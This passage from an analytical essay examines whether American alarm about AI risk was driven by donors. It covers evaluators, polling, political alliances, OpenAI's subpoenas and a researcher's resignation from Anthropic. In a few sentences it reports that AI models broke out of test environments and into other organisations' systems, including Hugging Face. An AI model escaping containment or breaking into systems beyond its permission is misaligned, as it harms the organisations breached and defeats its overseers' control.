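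In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access and said that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said the company was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture has no obvious ties to the effective altruist network, but it has a business partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to large companies. Critics who object to METR's friendships have reason to object to this partnership too.

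METR's published reports will be a better test of its independence than its staff's biographies. METR had already agreed to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. If it publishes findings that embarrass Anthropic and keeps its access, the charge of favouritism will be harder to sustain. Favourable reports would be weaker evidence of independence, because outsiders cannot see everything the evaluators saw.

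### Hawley, Bannon and Sanders

Politicians do not split neatly into right and left over AI risk, although attacks on "woke" effective altruists suggest that they do. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to Department of Energy tests before deploying them. Hawley supports Trump on most issues but had opposed the ban on state AI laws. He distrusts large technology companies and worries about their effects on workers and children.

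Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence in October 2025. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it. Bannon treats transhumanism as a threat to humanity, and his programme *War Room* has an editor who covers it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who do not share Bannon's politics, also criticise transhumanism.

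Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, discussed the dangers of AI with Geoffrey Hinton at a public event in November 2025. The next month he called for a halt to building data centres. He is mainly concerned about jobs and the power of billionaires, but he also takes seriously the possibility of losing control of AI. A halt would slow the AI companies more than anything in Amodei's essay, and it would hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals.

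Hawley, Bannon and Sanders can therefore oppose the companies together without agreeing about what AI is likely to do. None of them is an effective altruist, and Bannon and Sanders would probably reject much of the movement's philosophy. Their support for restrictions is evidence against the claim that all such demands come from one donor network, though that network may fund some of the people and groups they work with.

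The super PACs also supported candidates from both parties. Rouhandeh (2026) found in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. Public First supported Republican congresswoman Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed evaluating AI for nuclear risks. It also helped Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, defeat a challenger from her party's left. Leading the Future supported Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, while his father, Leon, backed Anthropic in court.

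Money from AI sceptics was more one-sided. Rouhandeh counted $9 million spent attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Members of Congress also divide clearly by party over data centres. On a five-point scale of support for them, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, though their positions on AI as a whole were more mixed. If voters come to equate AI with data centres, the partisan division may widen.

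Politicians of both parties have also used the warnings against the people who give them. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said on election night that "tech titans build bunkers" even as they warn that their own creations could cause extinction. The signatories of the MisAnthropic statement made much the same charge of hypocrisy. The Trump-aligned think tank quoted Anthropic's warnings to support a ban on the company's products.

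New federal laws will need these alliances. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republicans, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Hawley is an obvious candidate. The 60-vote rule also protects state laws, since Republicans who want to override them with a national law would need even more votes from the other party.

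## Was public alarm about AI manufactured by donors?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued on X that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors and the groups they support, and claimed that their "propaganda money" had changed the American debate. As Roytburg reported, his evidence was that 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Open Philanthropy answered that much of its work promotes scientific and technological progress, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks.

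Donors have now committed more than the $1 billion figure Sacks cited from Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research, but much of that money paid for laboratory work and training, not publicity. If donors had caused Americans' distrust of AI, that distrust should have grown as they spent more, and Americans should mainly fear what the donors fear.

### China and the United States

The two percentages come from the polling company Ipsos, and Stanford University published them in its AI Index. In spring 2024 Ipsos asked people online in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. It had asked the same question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. At that time, 78 percent agreed in China and 35 percent in the United States. The gap between the two countries grew by only one point, from 43 to 44, and Americans became slightly more favourable to AI.

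Americans' answers are also not unusual for a rich country. In 2024, 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of Dutch respondents agreed with the statement, although the donors have concentrated their political work on Washington and London. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

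### When distrust rose

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has a better series of surveys on American opinion. It asks large samples of adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Pew survey | American adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---:|---:|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
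| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

All of the lasting increase in public concern came in the eight months after December 2022. In those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and the pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement were in the news. Pew's figures do not show how much each contributed. Donors funded most of the work of the group behind the extinction statement, so they may have contributed to the rise. But concern then stayed level for two years, while the largest donor kept increasing its grants.

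Fear of extinction did not grow over those two years either. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In June 2025 the figure was 43 percent.

The next big change in opinion was about data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites three separate trackers, including Gallup's, that show an evenly divided public turning against building them in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. People can dislike a data centre because of its noise or their power bill without having any view on superintelligence.

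### What people fear

In 2025, Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27 percent, was that AI weakens human skills and relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports similar worries from a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

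People are much more likely to express concern about extinction when a pollster brings it up. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In September 2026, after a widely read warning from a former Anthropic researcher, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64 percent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the safety movement, quoted the poll on his blog thezvi but suspected that such results exaggerate how much people care. The wording also makes it easy to agree, because voters only have to think that a threat is possible. More voters, 80 percent, expected AI to cause widespread job losses within ten years.

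These answers fit what Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg: most people worry about immediate harms such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the dangers that worry rich donors. Sacks could reply that some of the same donors also fund groups that campaign about children or jobs. But parents and workers had reasons to worry about both regardless of what donors funded.

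### Testing which messages work

In a paper dated 10 November 2025, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala concluded that almost three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. Both take the risk of extinction seriously, and they work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make people care more about AI's dangers.

In October 2025 they and their co-authors tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans recruited online, with three messages on each of six themes (children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk). They weighted the results by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference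 scaling, prevents respondents from rating every message highly, as they could with ordinary ratings.

Messages about jobs ranked first, closely followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

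The test measured which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition, not which messages they believed. It also gave only relative scores, so even the winning messages might have moved very few people. With three messages per theme, one bad sentence can pull down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction made readers take the danger somewhat more seriously, so people can apparently accept the warning without feeling an urge to act on it.

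The result makes it unlikely that extinction messages alone produced a large popular backlash. However, the paper partly supports Sacks's suspicion, because it is a plan for influencing the public. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted people into 20 groups, identified two that seemed especially easy to mobilise, and recommended talking to the public about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They published this strategy, but someone who signs a petition about chatbots and children may not know that its organisers are mainly worried about extinction.

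### The industry's own persuasion

AI companies spend far more on getting people to like AI. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that companies offering generative AI spent more than $1 billion on digital advertising in the United States in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Weiss-Blatt found that donors had taken roughly a decade to give the cause about as much. Most of these advertisements sell products and do not mention regulation, but they show AI as helpful and normal, which is how Sacks wants Americans to see it.

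The industry also pays for political messages. In November 2025 Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC network Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign for a single national law. The New York Times reported that Meta spent about $6 million in late 2025 on television advertisements praising the jobs its data centres bring. Public opinion still turned against data centres a few months later.

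The side with much more money has been losing the public argument about AI, which is evidence against the view that money explains what Americans believe about it. Advertising might still have slowed that side's losses, and a warning from a famous scientist probably persuades more people per dollar than a commercial does.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI suspected that a rich opponent, Elon Musk, was behind its critics. Musk was suing to stop the company's restructuring, and OpenAI used that lawsuit to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it, at least seven by NBC News's count. One was Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin disclosed this publicly in October. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door while he and his wife were eating dinner. The subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. At the time, Encode was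 campaigning for SB 53, the California law on frontier models. The law was unrelated to Musk's case.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit, and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. That is a better reason to ask about Musk's money than to demand messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

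The subpoenas seem to have produced little. Calvin said that Encode had no funding from Musk, and that it objected to handing over its documents and never heard back. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog, also denied taking Musk's money. OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, former employee and congressional office he had spoken to about the restructuring. No document known to have come out since contradicts either man. But because Encode did not hand over its files, the episode is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The subpoenas mainly hurt the nonprofits. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover his group after the subpoenas became known.

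Encode does have a wealthy backer, Jaan Tallinn, but nobody needed a subpoena to discover that, since his fund publishes its grants.

### The night Jacob Coxon resigned

The strongest case for saying the alarm was organised came a year later. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, specialising in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI's own developers seriously think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within about two weeks the thread had more than 170 million views, which measure how often X displayed it rather than how many people read it.

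Amuse on X, a newsletter whose writer, Alexander Muse, largely sides with Sacks, reconstructed the evening in Eastern time:

- At 7:46 pm the Wall Street Journal published its story about the resignation.
- At 8:04 pm Coxon posted his thread, from an account with almost no history.
- By 8:19 pm three professional advocates had shared it with comments: Calvin, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.
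- At about 8:31 pm someone who worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving did the same.
- At 9:27 pm Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning.

Coxon had obviously spoken to the Journal beforehand. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Journal's story, includes his explanation that he joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. People who resign in protest often brief a reporter first, and Muse thinks the Journal simply published a few minutes early.

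Tallinn's fund has supported both Encode and the AI Futures Project. Muse also cites a grant to the AI Policy Institute, but he links Wildeford to the AI Policy Network and does not explain how the two organizations are connected. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. Coxon's account is enough to explain how quickly the thread spread. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that he told the Washington Post he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he said he had decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

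Sacks went further on his podcast and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave like this. The evidence was Coxon's fellowship at Newspeak House, a residential college in London for people interested in technology and politics, and a scholarship of about $20,000 he received in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Muse admits that these facts fit either story. People who knew Coxon did not describe him as an activist. A former colleague at OpenAI called him a "normal researcher", and he stayed in pretraining after a friend argued that the work could be dangerous for the world.

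### The communications firm

On 9 September the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He replied, "Not at all." Two weeks later Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with him. It cited two people with direct knowledge and an email, also dated 9 September, in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires.

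If the report is right, Coxon's answer to Baier was at best misleading. He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before posting it. That could still be true if the firm became involved only the next day. The evidence for earlier planning is a claim that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post that copies Pirate Wires' summary, attributes this claim to a single source. Nobody has established who, if anyone, paid for the firm's work with Coxon.

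DEY. has represented Eliezer Yudkowsky and worked with Soares's institute, so it had an interest in the story. But its clients do not all support the same cause. RedState lists the Ford and Gates foundations as clients, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* adds Timnit Gebru, who has argued for years that fears of extinction distract from real harms.

### Organised, but also sincere?

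People often organise to spread a message they sincerely believe, as trade unions, churches and companies do when they hire press officers. The organisation behind Coxon's thread included at least a briefed newspaper and a group chat, and probably a professional firm. To show that he was insincere, critics would need other evidence, such as a payment or private messages in which he doubted what he wrote.

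His finances suggest that he meant it. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, giving them up as the company prepared to go public. If he had planned the exit as a stunt, he could have waited two months and kept the shares, though giving them up also made him more credible. He still owned OpenAI shares, which could gain value if he damaged Anthropic, but he accused OpenAI too and called for an industry-wide slowdown that would probably hurt both companies.

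Support from Anthropic's staff is stronger evidence because they had more to lose. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said the company did not yet have a plan. This was an awkward admission for a senior employee to make with a share offering planned. Lichtenberg also lists the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton among the Anthropic staff who backed Coxon, although Benton had left for METR in late August, according to Hindustan Times. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

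Muse finds it suspicious that Anthropic has not disowned Hubinger, since this makes an individual's estimate look like an official one. In an unverified post about METR, which Protos relayed, Kevin Bass also claimed that "AI doom" stories raise the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, and that the stake then helps pay for more such stories through the Tarbell Center. Coxon's thread fits this theory poorly, because in it Coxon told future shareholders that Anthropic was being reckless.

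Critics are right that Coxon revealed no secrets, although the press attention made it look as if he had. When Wired asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He was predicting that competition would force it to. He rejects the word "whistleblower" himself because, he says, he only said publicly what AI researchers say to each other in private.

Neither his sincerity nor his publicist has any bearing on whether the forecast is true. Reporter.gr quotes him as saying that in some of the more aggressive scenarios, things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, which is soon enough for people to check.

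### Why this warning spread

Other researchers had resigned with much the same message. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post got about one million when he left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". The main donors and many of the same advocates were already active both times, so their existence cannot explain why Coxon's thread reached so many more people, though better organisation may explain part of the difference.

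The incidents of the summer probably explain more of the alarm than donors do. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. When Leike's post appeared, its readers had seen nothing like the attack on Hugging Face. By September many people were also angry about data centres.

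Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often. A cascade can start by chance and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The 170 million views are therefore no evidence that Coxon was more right than Leike or Sharma.

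The thread increased voters' attention to AI. Shor estimated that the issue gained as much importance to them in one week as in the previous year. Even then, it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime.

Politicians reacted faster. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon the next morning in support of a bill to pause advanced AI development. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill five days before the resignation. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had persuaded Casar to take extinction seriously, a clear example of advocates changing a lawmaker's mind with a book anyone could buy. Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND's part in Biden's executive order, called the risk "scary as hell". Soares used to struggle to get meetings in Congress, but when he went to Washington that month to see one representative, at least six members came to ask him questions.
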